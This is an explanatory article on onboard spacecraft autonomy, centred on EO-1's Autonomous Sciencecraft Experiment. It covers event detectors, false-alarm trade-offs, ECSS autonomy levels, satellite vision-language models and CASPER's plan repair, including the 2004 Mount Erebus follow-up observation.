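# Onboard autonomy in spacecraft: acting before the ground knows, and how such action is supervised

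## What it means for a spacecraft to act before the ground knows

Onboard autonomy is the use of software on a spacecraft to choose actions based on what the spacecraft observes. Engineers use it when people on Earth could not respond soon enough to an event in space or on the planet below. The best documented case is Earth Observing One (EO-1), a satellite that NASA launched in November 2000 to test new instruments for imaging land. From 2003, EO-1 also ran the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), a set of programs that searched new images for eruptions, floods and breaking ice, and could then schedule another image of the same place without waiting for approval from the ground.

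Most spacecraft do not work like this, and the ordinary way of running one explains why anybody would want the alternative.

### Command sequences, ground contacts and telemetry

The Carruthers Geocoronal Observatory is a NASA spacecraft that photographs, in ultraviolet light, the thin cloud of hydrogen around the Earth. It launched in September 2025 and began its two-year science plan on 1 March 2026. It circles a point between the Earth and the Sun, staying 1.3 to 1.8 million kilometres from the Earth. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (Craig, Immel and colleagues, 2026) describes how two universities run it. Scientists at the University of Illinois write an observing plan in blocks, each of which sets where to point, which filter to use, how long to expose and how often. Controllers at the University of California, Berkeley, convert the blocks into a list of timed commands,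 called a command sequence, check it against the spacecraft's limits and send it up. The spacecraft stores the sequence and runs each command at its set time. After the initial checkout, the controllers expect to send commands for immediate execution mainly when something has gone wrong, or when they adjust an instrument and want to see the result at once.

Telemetry is the measurements and status reports that a spacecraft sends to the ground. Data can travel in either direction only during a ground contact, or pass, the short period when the spacecraft is in touch with a ground station. Carruthers has several passes a week through NASA's Deep Space Network, totaling about twelve hours, so nobody can see the spacecraft's condition for about 93% of the week. Controllers watch the telemetry during the pass. Afterwards, software compares the values with set limits and alerts an on-call operator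 if any are out of range. A fault that begins just after a pass can be many hours old by the time the operator is alerted.

EO-1 orbited only 705 kilometres up but was hardly better connected, because a satellite in low orbit passes over any one station in minutes. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) report in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* that it had eight ten-minute contacts a day. It was therefore out of contact about 94% of the time, with gaps of 170 minutes if the passes were evenly spaced. Operators saw live telemetry during a pass, but data recorded between passes took about 24 hours to become available. They might therefore learn of an anomaly that began and ended between two passes a day later, after several more contacts with the satellite.

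Distance adds a delay that more antennas cannot remove. Radio signals travel at 300,000 kilometres a second, so a command takes four to six seconds to reach Carruthers. Mars is between roughly 55 and 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, and a round trip takes twice as long. EO-1's operators had limited contact with the spacecraft but a delay of only a few thousandths of a second, whereas operators of a Mars mission face both limited contact and long delays. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for more adaptable deep-space missions, adds two other limits, narrow bandwidth and how much a ground team can interpret and decide.

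### Four times

Suppose a volcano erupts. Software on a satellite finds the lava in an image and schedules a second image, and some time later an operator reads about the eruption. There are four times in this story: when the event happens, when the software detects it, when the software commits the spacecraft to a response, and when operators learn of the event. On a spacecraft that people run entirely from the ground, operators learn of the event before any response begins, since the response is theirs. Acting before the ground knows means this order instead:

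event ≤ detection ≤ action < operators learn of the event

The time between a spacecraft's action and the moment operators learn of it matters as much as the order of the two events, because nobody on the ground can correct a mistake during that time. On EO-1 it could last from minutes to more than a day. At Mars it cannot be shorter than the signal delay, even during a communications pass.

"Operators" has to mean people, not the station that receives the signal. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), Daniel Baker and Sean Phillips propose scales of autonomy for spacecraft and for ground systems, and describe a ground system that carries out its own plans against faults and risks without human approval. Such a system could respond to incoming data before anyone had looked at it.

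Four ordinary cases show how much the definition catches.

A stored, timed command lets a spacecraft work unattended, but it does not make the spacecraft act before its operators know. For example, Carruthers turns a filter wheel while out of contact with the ground. Nobody sees the wheel turn, but operators wrote the command and know when it will run, and there is no event for the spacecraft to detect.

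Automation, which means carrying out a response that people fixed in advance for a specified condition, can also act before the ground knows. With a thermostat, the temperature falls, a sensor registers the fall, a heater switches on, and operators find out at the next pass, if at all. Events follow the same order when a spacecraft enters safe mode, a minimal state that keeps it powered and reachable until operators intervene. If the Carruthers spacecraft exceeds a critical limit, it first turns towards the Sun in a slow roll and, if that is not enough, shuts down its instruments. Operators may not hear of it for hours. In both cases, people chose the response long before the event, and the equipment on board only had to recognise the condition.

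The follow-up image, by contrast, involves autonomy in the sense used for ASE. In the scenario that Chien and colleagues describe, EO-1 photographs Mount Etna and the detection software finds fresh lava. This produces a goal, a statement of what is wanted, which here is more images of the site. Planning software then has to fit the new observation among those already scheduled. If two observations together would draw more power than the satellite has, the software may delete one of them or make another permitted repair, such as moving it. The software makes this choice on board, based on what the satellite has just seen and the state of its plan, without anyone on the ground having decided beforehand which observation would give way that day.

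Planning took tens of minutes, but the satellite could not take the second image until it passed over Etna again. EO-1 had at least ten usable overflights of a site in every 16 days, or one every 38 hours on average, so operators might well know about the lava by then. Only the change of plan reliably happened before they knew. In the scenario, the satellite keeps any image in which the software finds no activity and never sends it down. If the software had missed a small eruption, operators might never have learned of it from EO-1.

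### Automation against autonomy

The order of the four times is independent of whether the spacecraft makes a choice. A thermostat acts before the ground knows but makes no choice. Software can also, at least on paper, make a choice and tell the ground before acting. At Level 3 of the scale in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), the software devises courses of action for the mission and presents them to the ground for approval, though it may respond to faults and risks without asking. At Level 4 it carries out its courses of action and reports them, and at Level 5 it sets its own mission parameters and reports when asked. Baker and Phillips observe that as the levels rise, the exchange with the ground shifts from individual commands and nearly raw data to tasks, goals and eventually strategies.

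Autonomous planning differs from simpler automation in what people decide beforehand. Both follow rules that people wrote, and a fixed rule such as "if more than a set number of pixels are hot, photograph the site again on the next overflight" might well yield the same picture of Etna that ASE would have scheduled. But the fixed rule specifies the response, while a planner is given only constraints and permitted ways of repairing a plan, which leaves the result open. Reviewers can read a short list of fixed responses in full before launch, but they can't read every plan that a planner might produce, so they have to judge its method and a sample of its results.

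In *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft*, Baker, Wojcik and Phillips (2025) prefer a sliding scale, on which a machine becomes more autonomous as it relies less on its design and on the knowledge its makers gave it. This scale probably describes autonomy more accurately than any sharp line, but a sharp line is still useful to anyone who must decide how to supervise a given function.

Writers on spacecraft use the word "autonomous" much more loosely, so a reader has to check what each one means. Craig and colleagues call the operation of Carruthers "largely autonomous", although day to day the spacecraft executes lists of commands from Berkeley. They credit ChatGPT with the first draft of the paper, so they may not have chosen the phrase carefully. Ono and colleagues call the earliest spacecraft, such as the 1959 American lunar probe Pioneer 4, fully autonomous in execution but not adaptive.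 On Pioneer 4, a hydraulic timer released the mechanism that slowed its spin, and moonlight was to trigger a photoelectric sensor. The probe had no receiver, so nobody could send it a command. The timer is a timed command in hardware, and the sensor is automation. By Ono and colleagues' account, spacecraft became less autonomous once they had computers and command receivers, because people on the ground could then diagnose problems and make decisions.

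### The European levels

*Space segment operability* (2025) distinguishes four levels of autonomy in carrying out normal mission operations. Many engineers will meet this scale in contracts and design reviews. The document replaced a 2008 edition and comes from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which the European Space Agency works with national agencies and industry associations. Each level is defined by the functions performed on board, which determine what remains for the ground to do.

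| Level | What the spacecraft does | What it leaves to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Runs stored commands for safety purposes only | Control of normal operations in real time |
| E2 | Stores a schedule of commands and releases them when due | Every activity and its timing |
| E3 | Starts actions and stored procedures in response to events | Which events count, and what each one sets off |
| E4 | Replans the mission to meet goals | The goals, and the limits the plan must respect |

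Carruthers, as its operators describe it, fits E2, and EO-1 under ASE fits E4. Acting early on a detected event becomes part of normal operations at E3. Choice in the fuller sense begins at E4, so the boundary between automation and autonomy lies roughly between E3 and E4. The boundary is not exact because ECSS requires that onboard procedures be able to send any command and read any engineering telemetry that the ground could, so a long procedure with many branches can come close to choosing. The technology company GMV, in a summary of the older edition, *Autonomy in Space Systems*, labels E3 "semi-autonomous", which seems about right.

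The scale grades normal operations, and ECSS handles faults under separate requirements, so an E2 spacecraft can run its science from a fixed list and still enter safe mode unprompted. The levels also do not measure how long a spacecraft can manage alone. ECSS calls for every spacecraft to continue normal operations without ground contact for a number of days that each mission sets. For deep-space missions, the typical figure is ten days plus the longest conjunction, the period when the Sun is in the way of the radio link. A long enough list of timed commands will cover much of that time without the spacecraft deciding what to observe. All of this counts as onboard autonomy under ECSS's definition, which is managing normal or contingency operations without the ground for a given period.

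### Autonomy in each part

ECSS measures autonomy by how much of a mission's operation has moved on board. Baker and colleagues start instead with the spacecraft's parts. Their model is the nervous system, in which a reflex pulls a hand from a hot surface without waiting for the brain. They propose that engineers aim to build a small autonomy function around every control loop in the spacecraft, and they argue against a single master program that oversees everything.

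A control loop compares a desired value with a measured one and acts on the difference. If r is the desired value and f the measurement, the controller works to bring the error, e = r − f, towards zero. The autonomy loop, which sits outside the control loop, receives a goal, monitors the surroundings and exchanges messages with other parts of the spacecraft. It uses this information to set r or change the controller's mode. For example, the control loop for a solar panel motor turns the panels whenever the electric current drops, so as to find the Sun again. When the satellite enters the Earth's shadow, turning the panels cannot restore the current. The autonomy loop, alerted to the eclipse by a message from elsewhere in the spacecraft, locks the panels in place and releases them when sunlight returns. A higher-level function could override the autonomy loop, for example while an instrument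 is making an observation that the panels' movement would disturb.

Locking the panels is automation by the distinction drawn above, because designers fix both the condition and the response. Baker and colleagues would largely accept this. They grant that decision trees and simple state machines can handle most tasks at this level, and that spacecraft already have much of this capability. Choices arise at a higher level, where a function responsible for all power generation has to weigh expected demand against ageing equipment, and might even let a section of solar cells burn out to complete a critical task. Baker and colleagues describe their examples as idealised, and the paper leaves open how engineers would test such functions individually or together.

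The proposal is most useful for correcting the habit of calling a whole spacecraft autonomous or not. EO-1 was both, because its planner chose among observations while the underlying flight software, which runs the subsystems and executes commands, had its own fault protection with responses that people had fixed in advance.

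## How software on board detects an event

EO-1's planner could respond to an eruption only after a separate detection program had found one in an image. These programs were simple because the satellite had little computing power to spare. Each one computed a score from an image and compared the score with a limit. A score beyond the limit was a trigger, a detection result that causes the software to start a response.

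### Twelve bands out of 220

The images came from Hyperion, one of three instruments on EO-1. For each 30-metre patch of ground, Hyperion measured brightness in more than 220 narrow bands, from violet light at 0.4 micrometres to infrared at 2.5 micrometres. Water, ice, rock and leaves reflect these bands in different proportions, so the pattern of brightness in a pixel is a clue to what lies there. According to Chien and colleagues, the satellite stored the full observation, a strip 7.7 kilometres wide and at least 50 kilometres long. The autonomy software then read back about 30 kilometres of the strip, a frame of 256 by 1,024 pixels, in only 12 bands of the team's choice.

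ASE also had little processing power. It could use about 4 million instructions a second, or 15 for each pixel in the frame. A detector that needed 1,000 instructions per pixel would finish in about a minute if nothing else was running. One that needed 100,000, as a modern neural network easily might, would take nearly two hours.

The detectors also had to work with partly calibrated data. The onboard software corrected only for gain, which is how strongly the instrument responds to a given amount of light. Processing on the ground can also remove the instrument's background signal and the effect of the air between the satellite and the surface. Without those corrections, the same lake may look brighter on a hazy day, so a limit that suits one image may suit the next less well.

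### Lava, ice, floods and clouds

The thermal detector looked for peaks in the infrared. Every warm surface gives off radiation, and the hotter the surface, the shorter the wavelength at which it radiates most:

peak wavelength in micrometres ≈ 2,900 / temperature in kelvins

Fresh lava at 1,100 °C radiates most strongly near 2.1 micrometres, just inside Hyperion's range, while ground at 15 °C peaks near 10 micrometres, far beyond it. At Hyperion's longest wavelengths, ordinary ground only reflects sunlight, which is weak there, so lava stands out, especially at night. In one result from 7 May 2004, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, the detector marked hot pixels in the lava lake at the summit of Mount Erebus in Antarctica.

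Finding a thaw took two steps. A classifier from Arizona State University used six bands to label each pixel as snow, water, ice or land. The software then counted the labels and computed

ice fraction = ice / (ice + water)

If a lake shows 900 ice pixels and 100 water pixels, the ice fraction is 0.9. If a later image shows 300 and 700, the fraction has fallen to 0.3 and the lake is thawing. The team applied this to Round Lake in Minnesota and used the same classifier to follow sea ice breaking up in polar regions. The fraction has an advantage over a count of ice pixels because a cloud that hides half the lake removes both ice and water pixels, and so may leave the fraction about the same. But the fraction means little when only a handful of pixels remain, and snow on the ice could distort it because the formula leaves out pixels classified as snow.

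To detect floods, a program from the University of Arizona classified pixels as water or land and compared the two counts with those from a baseline image of the same place. More water than in the baseline suggested a flood, and a falling water count suggested that the flood was receding. The program relied on ratios between the brightness of different spectral bands, which also picked up the changes that flooding causes in vegetation. A shaded slope that receives half the light is half as bright in both bands, so the ratio stays the same. Haze is harder to deal with because it adds light to both bands instead of multiplying it, which changes the ratio.

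The cloud detector compared brightness in six bands with fixed thresholds and labelled likely clouds. It was the first detector to run on the satellite, in March 2003, about a year before ASE first analysed an image on board and ordered another based on the result. It identified images that were too cloudy to be useful. It also supported a more general detector that looked for any change between two images of the same place, because the software had to rule out drifting clouds before identifying a change as a flood or a lava flow.

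The software used the scores to decide whether to move an image up the queue for transmission, delete it, or ask the planner for another observation. It could also send a summary. An eruption typically filled 5 to 30 of the 262,144 pixels in the frame, so sending only those pixels in a few useful bands, with their positions, cut the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the summary interested the scientists, they could ask for the whole observation while it remained on the recorder.

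### Classifiers made by hand and by machine

Members of the science team made the classifiers for lava, ice and floods by inspecting Hyperion images. Chien and colleagues call this process effective but laborious, and describe two attempts to automate it.

One was a brute-force search. The computer tried ratios of one band to another, with different thresholds, and kept the combination that best separated the classes. There are 24,090 ways to choose two bands from 220, too many for a person to test by eye but not for a computer on the ground. The other attempt used a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two classes, leaving as wide a margin as it can on either side. In its simplest form the result is a weighted sum,

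score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂ + b

where each x is the brightness of the pixel in one band, and the program learns the weights w and the constant b. A positive score puts the pixel in one class and a negative score in the other. Learning the weights takes a lot of computing, but engineers can do that part on Earth. On the satellite, this simple form needs a dozen multiplications per pixel.

The automated ratio did about as well as the hand-made classifier, and the support vector machines did as well or better. This is decent evidence that software could take over the tedious work of making classifiers by hand. It is weaker evidence of how often either kind of classifier would be wrong in service. Chien and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, and the comparison they show uses an image labelled by an expert, so a classifier that matches the labels also repeats any mistakes the expert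 made.

ASE also included trainable recognisers for shapes such as sand dunes and wind streaks. A test that examines each pixel separately cannot find these shapes, because a dune is made of the same sand as the ground around it. As of 2004, the team had not yet validated the recognisers in flight.

### The Diamantina flood

The flood detector's best-known success happened on the ground. In 2004 the hydrologists at the University of Arizona ordered some EO-1 images to test their program in the laboratory, and it detected a flood on the Diamantina River in Australia. "We didn't know the Diamantina River was flooding," said Felipe Ip, a doctoral student on the project, in a university news release that Spaceflight Now carried that June. Chien and colleagues later described it as a rare monsoonal flood.

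This is a better test than rerunning the program on a known event, because the developers could not have tuned it to find a flood they had not heard of. They had developed it by comparing satellite images with on-site observations at 11 basins near Tucson, where the city's water utility lets Colorado River water soak into the ground and regularly dries the basins out. Still, this is a single detection, reported in a news release from the university that made the software. The release includes no count of the images in which the program found nothing or reported a flood that was not there.

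The satellite also took no action. EO-1 had already sent the images down, and the program ran on a computer in Arizona. It detected the flood before the operators learned of it, though people living along the river presumably knew first. The team planned to run the flood software aboard EO-1, in nearly full autonomous mode, starting in July.

### Missed events and false alarms

Each of these detectors needs a threshold, and no threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed events. For example, if the thermal detector wrongly classifies one pixel in 100,000 as hot, a frame of 262,144 pixels will contain 2.6 false hot pixels on average. If one hot pixel were enough for a trigger, about 93% of frames without an eruption would cause a false trigger, assuming that the errors fall at random. Requiring five hot pixels lowers this to about 13%, and requiring ten lowers it to less than one frame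 in a thousand. But real eruptions covered as few as five pixels, so requiring ten would miss the small ones, which are often the ones nobody has noticed yet.

Rare events make the problem worse. Imagine 1,000 scenes, of which 10 contain a real event, and a detector that catches 95% of events and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other scenes:

true triggers = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false triggers = 0.02 × 990 ≈ 20

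Only about a third of the triggers are real, even though the detector is working properly, because empty scenes outnumber scenes with events by 99 to 1. A stricter threshold might catch 80% of events and raise false alarms in 0.2% of empty scenes, giving 8 true triggers and 2 false ones. It would also miss two events per 1,000 scenes, up from an average of 0.5. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the detector's performance, because a detector that never reported anything would be 99% accurate in the same 1,000 scenes.

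Which threshold is better depends on what happens after the trigger. If p is the probability that a trigger is real, F the cost of responding to nothing and M the cost of failing to respond to a real event, a response is worth making when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

With p at about one third, this holds whenever a missed event costs more than about twice as much as a false response.

It almost certainly holds for an extra image. EO-1 made about 100 science observations a week, so the 1,000 scenes would take ten weeks, and the 20 false triggers would waste two observations a week. The extra image also checks the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would confirm 9 of the 9.5 true detections and fewer than one of the 20 false ones. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a hot factory roof that causes one false detection will probably cause another.

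When a satellite deletes images, some detection errors become permanent. If it discards every scene in which it finds no event, it loses the images of any event it misses, as with the small eruption in the Etna scenario. If it discards cloudy scenes, a false alarm deletes a clear image that the software mistook for a cloudy one. False alarms make up a smaller share of detections here than they do for rare events, because clouds are common. If 600 of the 1,000 scenes are cloudy and the detection and false-alarm rates are again 95% and 2%, the filter deletes 570 cloudy images and 8 clear ones. Whether losing those 8 is acceptable depends on what they show. An ash plume looks much like a cloud, so a filter might lose images of eruptions more often than its average error rate suggests. Operators cannot count mistakes in images they never receive, but they could ask the satellite to send down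 a small random sample of the images it rejects.

The threshold is hardest to set for public alerts. People could die if the software misses a real flood, which is a reason to set the threshold low, but if two alerts in three are false, people will soon stop acting on them. At that rate, a detection justifies asking a forecaster to look at the image, but not sounding a siren.

### From thresholds to neural networks

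Φ-Sat-1, a small satellite that the European Space Agency flew in 2020, was built to discard cloudy images on board using a neural network, according to *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026). Its engineers described the network as the first deep neural network on an Earth observation satellite, in the title of a paper cited in *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026).

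A deep neural network passes an image through many layers of weighted sums, and learns the weights from labelled examples. The support vector machines for EO-1 also learned from examples, but they classified each pixel by its brightness in different bands. An image network can also use the neighbouring pixels, so it can learn the texture and edges of a cloud, which helps to distinguish it from snow. The network outputs a score, so someone must still decide how cloudy an image must be for the satellite to discard it. Discarding cloudy images saves transmission time but not the time spent taking them. The later CogniSAT-6 used its cloud detector to look ahead along the orbit and avoid photographing clouds. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* introduces this technique.

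A learned detector may work poorly when images from the flight instrument differ from the ones it was trained on. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (2026) describes how engineers addressed this on SpIRIT, a satellite about the size of a shoebox. They trained a cloud detector on Earth, then adapted it in flight to newly taken images. Sending all the training images down, or a complete set of new weights up, would have strained the radio link. The engineers instead worked from data small enough to fit in telemetry and sent up a limited number of labels, and the satellite retrained the detector on board.

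### Detection by prompt

NAVI-Orbital, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the company Loft Orbital, takes its instructions in plain English, whereas the detectors described so far look for things their makers chose in advance. It runs on the satellite YAM-9, which launched in November 2025 to test processors for AI in orbit, according to Loft Orbital's *Loft’s YAM-9 to Demonstrate New AI Compute Architecture in Space* (2025). NAVI-Orbital uses Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google DeepMind small enough to run on a laptop. Such a model cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A language model then processes these lists together with the written question, called a prompt, and produces an answer a fragment of a word at a time.

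The preprint *NAVI-Orbital* (Juan Delfa Victoria and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three programs. One coordinates the others, one classifies each scene and writes a description of it, and one answers operators' questions about the results. An operator can make the satellite look for something new by editing the prompt and sending it up. In the past, this meant writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and sending up new programs, according to the preprint as quoted in Nield's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (2026). The preprint had not been peer-reviewed when Nield wrote in July 2026.

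Editing a vision-language model's prompt is quick, but the wording determines what counts as an event, as a threshold does in other detectors. A model asked for "flooding" and a model asked for "any water outside the river channel" will report different scenes, and no numerical setting shows the operator how much the change in wording matters. Each new prompt is in effect a new detector, and someone has to measure its rates of missed events and false alarms before relying on it. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) treats prompting as a way to give a model new abilities after launch, in that case for inspecting other spacecraft. Careless wording can presumably also weaken a model's abilities.

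The test results so far provide little evidence of how well the software detects rare events. On the ground, NAVI-Orbital correctly classified 88.2% of 7,960 images from AID, a standard collection of aerial scenes, into categories such as beach, mountain and residential area. Sorting scenes into broad categories is easier than noticing that one river has flooded, and the figure cannot be converted into a false-alarm rate for floods. *OmniEarth* (2026) tested 19 other vision-language models on 28 kinds of task with satellite and aerial imagery, and found persistent weaknesses in fine-grained understanding, reasoning and robustness.

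There is even less evidence from orbit. The first demonstration took place on 16 April 2026, and by July the team had made two live captures, with more planned. The model worked on uncorrected images from an instrument it had never been trained on, a harder problem than the partly calibrated data that EO-1's detectors had to handle. Delfa Victoria and colleagues believe this was the first time a vision-language model had done such work entirely on a satellite. At least one other source makes a similar claim. *Payload Operation using On-Board Vision Language Model* (Nevo, 2026) presents work at the company ImageSat International as one of the first deployments of such a model on a satellite's payload processor.

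Neither the abstract of the preprint nor Nield's article reports a detection that changed what YAM-9 did next. The software described images and answered questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. By contrast, EO-1 began ordering its own follow-up images in April 2004, using a dozen bands and hand-made thresholds. Since the YAM-9 work, Loft Orbital (2026) has agreed to fly more JPL software for Earth science under a project called Federated Autonomous Measurement.

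## How EO-1 turned a detection into a new observation

To act on a trigger, EO-1's software had to make room for another image in a schedule that was already full. People on the ground used to do this job, following a procedure that Sherwood, Chien and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*. Once a week, a representative of the US Geological Survey ranked the requested images by hand and picked the most important for each 90-minute orbit, which had room for only one or two. Mission planners fitted the satellite's turns and transmissions around those images, and controllers sent up the commands a day at a time.

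Ground stations shipped data on tape, so a scientist often waited days for the first image of a forest fire. A request for a second image then went to the next weekly meeting. If that week's meeting had already taken place, the scientist had to negotiate with the operations team. Once the command sequence was on board, a change was rarely worth the risk.

### From a goal to an image and back

With ASE, controllers could send a week's goals for images and transmissions instead of a detailed command sequence for each day. They also had to send corrections, probably daily, because orbit predictions made a week ahead were too rough for accurate pointing.

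From there the loop ran on board. The planner, CASPER, expanded the goals into activities and gave each a start time. After the satellite took an image, detection software analysed it. This analysis was also an activity in the plan, and it ran at the lowest priority on the processor, so other work could delay it. If the result was a trigger, the software sent CASPER a new goal, and CASPER revised the plan. The executive program, SCL, turned the planned activities into commands, issued them and checked their effects. The flight software carried out the commands, the satellite took the new image, and the detection software analysed that one too.

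A second detection could therefore lead to a third image. Davies, Chien and colleagues report in *Maximizing Mission Science Return Through Use of Spacecraft Autonomy* that ASE built up a series of images of the 2004 eruption of Mount St Helens in this way. ASE could also discard an image and schedule another attempt if clouds covered more than half the scene.

### CASPER, SCL and the flight software

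CASPER stands for Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning, and SCL for Spacecraft Command Language. The three programs had to respond at different speeds, and engineers wrote each in a form that suited its speed.

| Software | What it did on EO-1 | Response time | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | Fitted goals into a plan | Tens of minutes | A model of activities, resources and timing |
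| SCL | Turned activities into commands and followed their effects | Seconds | Scripts and rules |
| Flight software | Controlled the subsystems and executed commands | Under a second | Program code in C |

A control loop that keeps a satellite pointing the right way cannot wait tens of minutes for a planner, so the flight software had to work independently of CASPER. CASPER had more time and could plan hours or days ahead, checking whether an image now would leave enough memory for one tomorrow. SCL connected the two. If CASPER scheduled "image Etna at 10:50", SCL would run a script that did A, then B, waited for condition C, and then did D. SCL sent its commands to the flight software in the same form as command sequences from the ground. It checked each command before sending it, which was one of several safeguards that overlapped with those in the other programs.

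The division also made ASE easier to change. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that engineers could change CASPER's assumptions about the satellite by sending up a new model file and restarting ASE. By contrast, a major new version of the software took three weeks to send up and days to check out, during which the mission lost observing time.

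CASPER used a model to predict how each activity would change the satellite's state, then compared the predictions with telemetry. The two often differed. Because the computer was short of processing power, the instruments commonly recorded for several seconds longer than planned, and the extra data used memory that the plan had reserved for something else. CASPER then replaced the predicted amount of free memory with the measured amount. If a later image no longer fitted in memory, CASPER had a conflict to resolve even without a new request.

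This made CASPER a continuous planner, one that keeps revising a plan while the spacecraft carries it out. Remote Agent, an earlier NASA experiment, planned on board the Deep Space One probe for a few days in 1999, but it produced a complete plan for one period at a time and did not analyse scientific data.

### How CASPER repaired a plan

CASPER used a method called iterative repair. It started with a plan that might contain conflicts, meaning violations of any constraint in the model, such as using more power than the satellite had at that moment. It found a conflict, changed the plan to remove it and checked again, until no conflicts remained. To change the plan, CASPER could move, add or remove an activity, replace an outline activity with its detailed steps, or do the reverse.

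The times and the recorder's 50-gigabit capacity in this example are invented. Each image takes up 20 gigabits, close to what EO-1 collected in one observation. The recorder starts empty. The plan is to image a forest at 10:00 and a lake at 11:40, then transmit the data at 13:10, which will clear the recorder. A detector has found lava in an earlier image, and the new goal is to image the volcano again at 10:50.

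CASPER inserts the volcano image and checks that, at every moment,

data stored ≤ recorder capacity

After the lake image, the recorder would have to hold 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 gigabits, so the plan has a conflict from 11:40 to 13:10. CASPER could delete any of the three images, move one of them to a later overflight, or add a transmission before 11:40 if a ground station will be in view. It chooses using weighted rules of thumb. Suppose it chooses to add a transmission at 11:00.

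| Check | Conflict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 gigabits of data on a 50-gigabit recorder | Add a transmission at 11:00 |
| 2 | Too little power from 11:00 to 11:02, while the satellite is still turning back from the volcano | Delete the added transmission |
| 3 | 60 gigabits of data on a 50-gigabit recorder | Delete the lake image |
| 4 | None | None needed |

The satellite photographs the forest and the volcano and postpones the lake. The plan is valid, but starting the extra transmission at 11:02 instead of 11:00 would have solved the power problem and kept all three images.

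CASPER could miss such a plan because iterative repair is a local search, which makes small changes to the current plan instead of comparing every possible plan. Comparing them all would take far too long. If a plan has ten conflicts and each has five possible repairs, there are nearly ten million combinations. A local search is much faster, but it can stop at a valid plan when a better one exists. It can also return to a conflict it has already repaired. At the third check, for example, CASPER might have added the same transmission again, which would have brought back the power conflict. So a valid plan may exist even if the search runs out of time without finding one.

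These are general weaknesses of local search, and Chien and colleagues give no figures for how often they made EO-1 miss an image. Dropping an observation unnecessarily is a modest loss for a satellite that takes about 100 a week, but it would matter more on a probe that flies past its target once. Even with a better search, a plan could pass every check and still be unsafe if the model is wrong, because "no conflicts" means only that the plan doesn't conflict with the constraints in the model.

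Sherwood and colleagues give another reason why the plans might not be the best possible. EO-1 turned by changing the speed of spinning wheels, and software on the ground calculated the commands for each turn from the satellite's starting orientation and wheel speeds. If CASPER changed the order of the images, these calculations would no longer apply, and the satellite had no software on board to redo them.

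The engineers solved this by having the satellite point straight down after each image. It also set its wheel speeds before each image and reset them afterwards. Every turn then started from the same position, so the commands from the ground remained correct in any order. This added some unnecessary turning and wheel adjustment, but Sherwood and colleagues did not expect it to matter much.

### Planning with 32 megabytes

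ASE could run 4 million instructions a second, while an ordinary desktop computer of the time could run 2,000 to 3,000 million. CASPER needed more computing than any other part of ASE. If it took 20 minutes to produce a plan using all of ASE's processing power, it ran about 4.8 billion instructions, which a desktop would have finished in about two seconds.

The engineers had no money for major changes to the existing CASPER planner, so they simplified the planning problem. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft*, by Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, reports that the engineers modeled only a handful of resources to limit the number of repairs CASPER would have to try. A coarser model makes planning faster, but the planner cannot account for anything the model leaves out.

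Memory was an even tighter limit. A week of operations included about 100 science observations and 50 ground contacts. Each observation required about 78 activities, such as turning the satellite, preparing the instrument, recording and turning back, which made about 7,800 activities for the observations alone. Chien and colleagues estimated that a full week at this level of detail would need about 224 megabytes, but CASPER had 32.

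To save memory, CASPER kept only an outline of the week, in which an observation could appear as a single item, and worked out the detailed activities shortly before they were due. It also deleted activities from memory once they were over. Planning about six hours ahead in detail took around 16 megabytes, half the available memory.

Chien and colleagues also mention detailed planning for the next day, which is hard to reconcile with six hours. Six hours fits the memory figures better. If memory use grows in proportion to time, planning one day in full detail needs 224 / 7 = 32 megabytes, which is the whole allocation and leaves nothing for the rest of the week. Planning six hours needs 8 megabytes, and the other 8 presumably held the outline and the planner's working data.

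Planning this way spread the work over the week, so the slow processor never had to plan all 7,800 activities at once. But two observations that fit together in the outline could conflict once CASPER worked out their details, perhaps six hours before the satellite was due to take them. By then there might be fewer ways to fix the plan. Still, working out Thursday's details on Monday would often have been wasted effort, because a new detection could easily make them useless.

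### Mount Erebus, May 2004

On 7 May 2004, according to NASA, ASE had its first well-known success in detecting volcanic heat and ordering another image, at Mount Erebus in Antarctica. Davies and colleagues describe the events without clock times, so the timeline has to start from the first image.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | EO-1 takes an image of Erebus |
| Time not published | Onboard software detects heat from the lava lake |
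| Time not published | CASPER schedules another image of Erebus and removes a routine one of Stromboli, a volcano in Italy |
| 2 hours after the first image | Scientists have the news |
| 7 hours after the first image | EO-1 takes the second image, which also shows heat |
| 14 May | ASE meets all its criteria for success |
| 25 June | NASA announces the detection |

EO-1 reported the detection in its ordinary telemetry, as a small image of the detector's output and a count of hot pixels. It had another chance to observe Erebus after only seven hours, instead of the usual day or two, because its near-polar orbits converge that far south.

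Scientists therefore knew about the heat five hours before the satellite took the second image. As in the Etna scenario, only the satellite's change of plan could have happened before they knew. It probably did, since Davies and colleagues list the rescheduling before the transmission of the summary, but no published time confirms this. In principle, people could have ordered the second image themselves in those five hours. Under the old procedure they would almost certainly have missed the chance, because the day's commands were already on board and were difficult to change. ASE's main advantage at Erebus was cutting out the weekly meeting and the manual rescheduling. It also delivered the news within hours, when the full data might have taken days to arrive.

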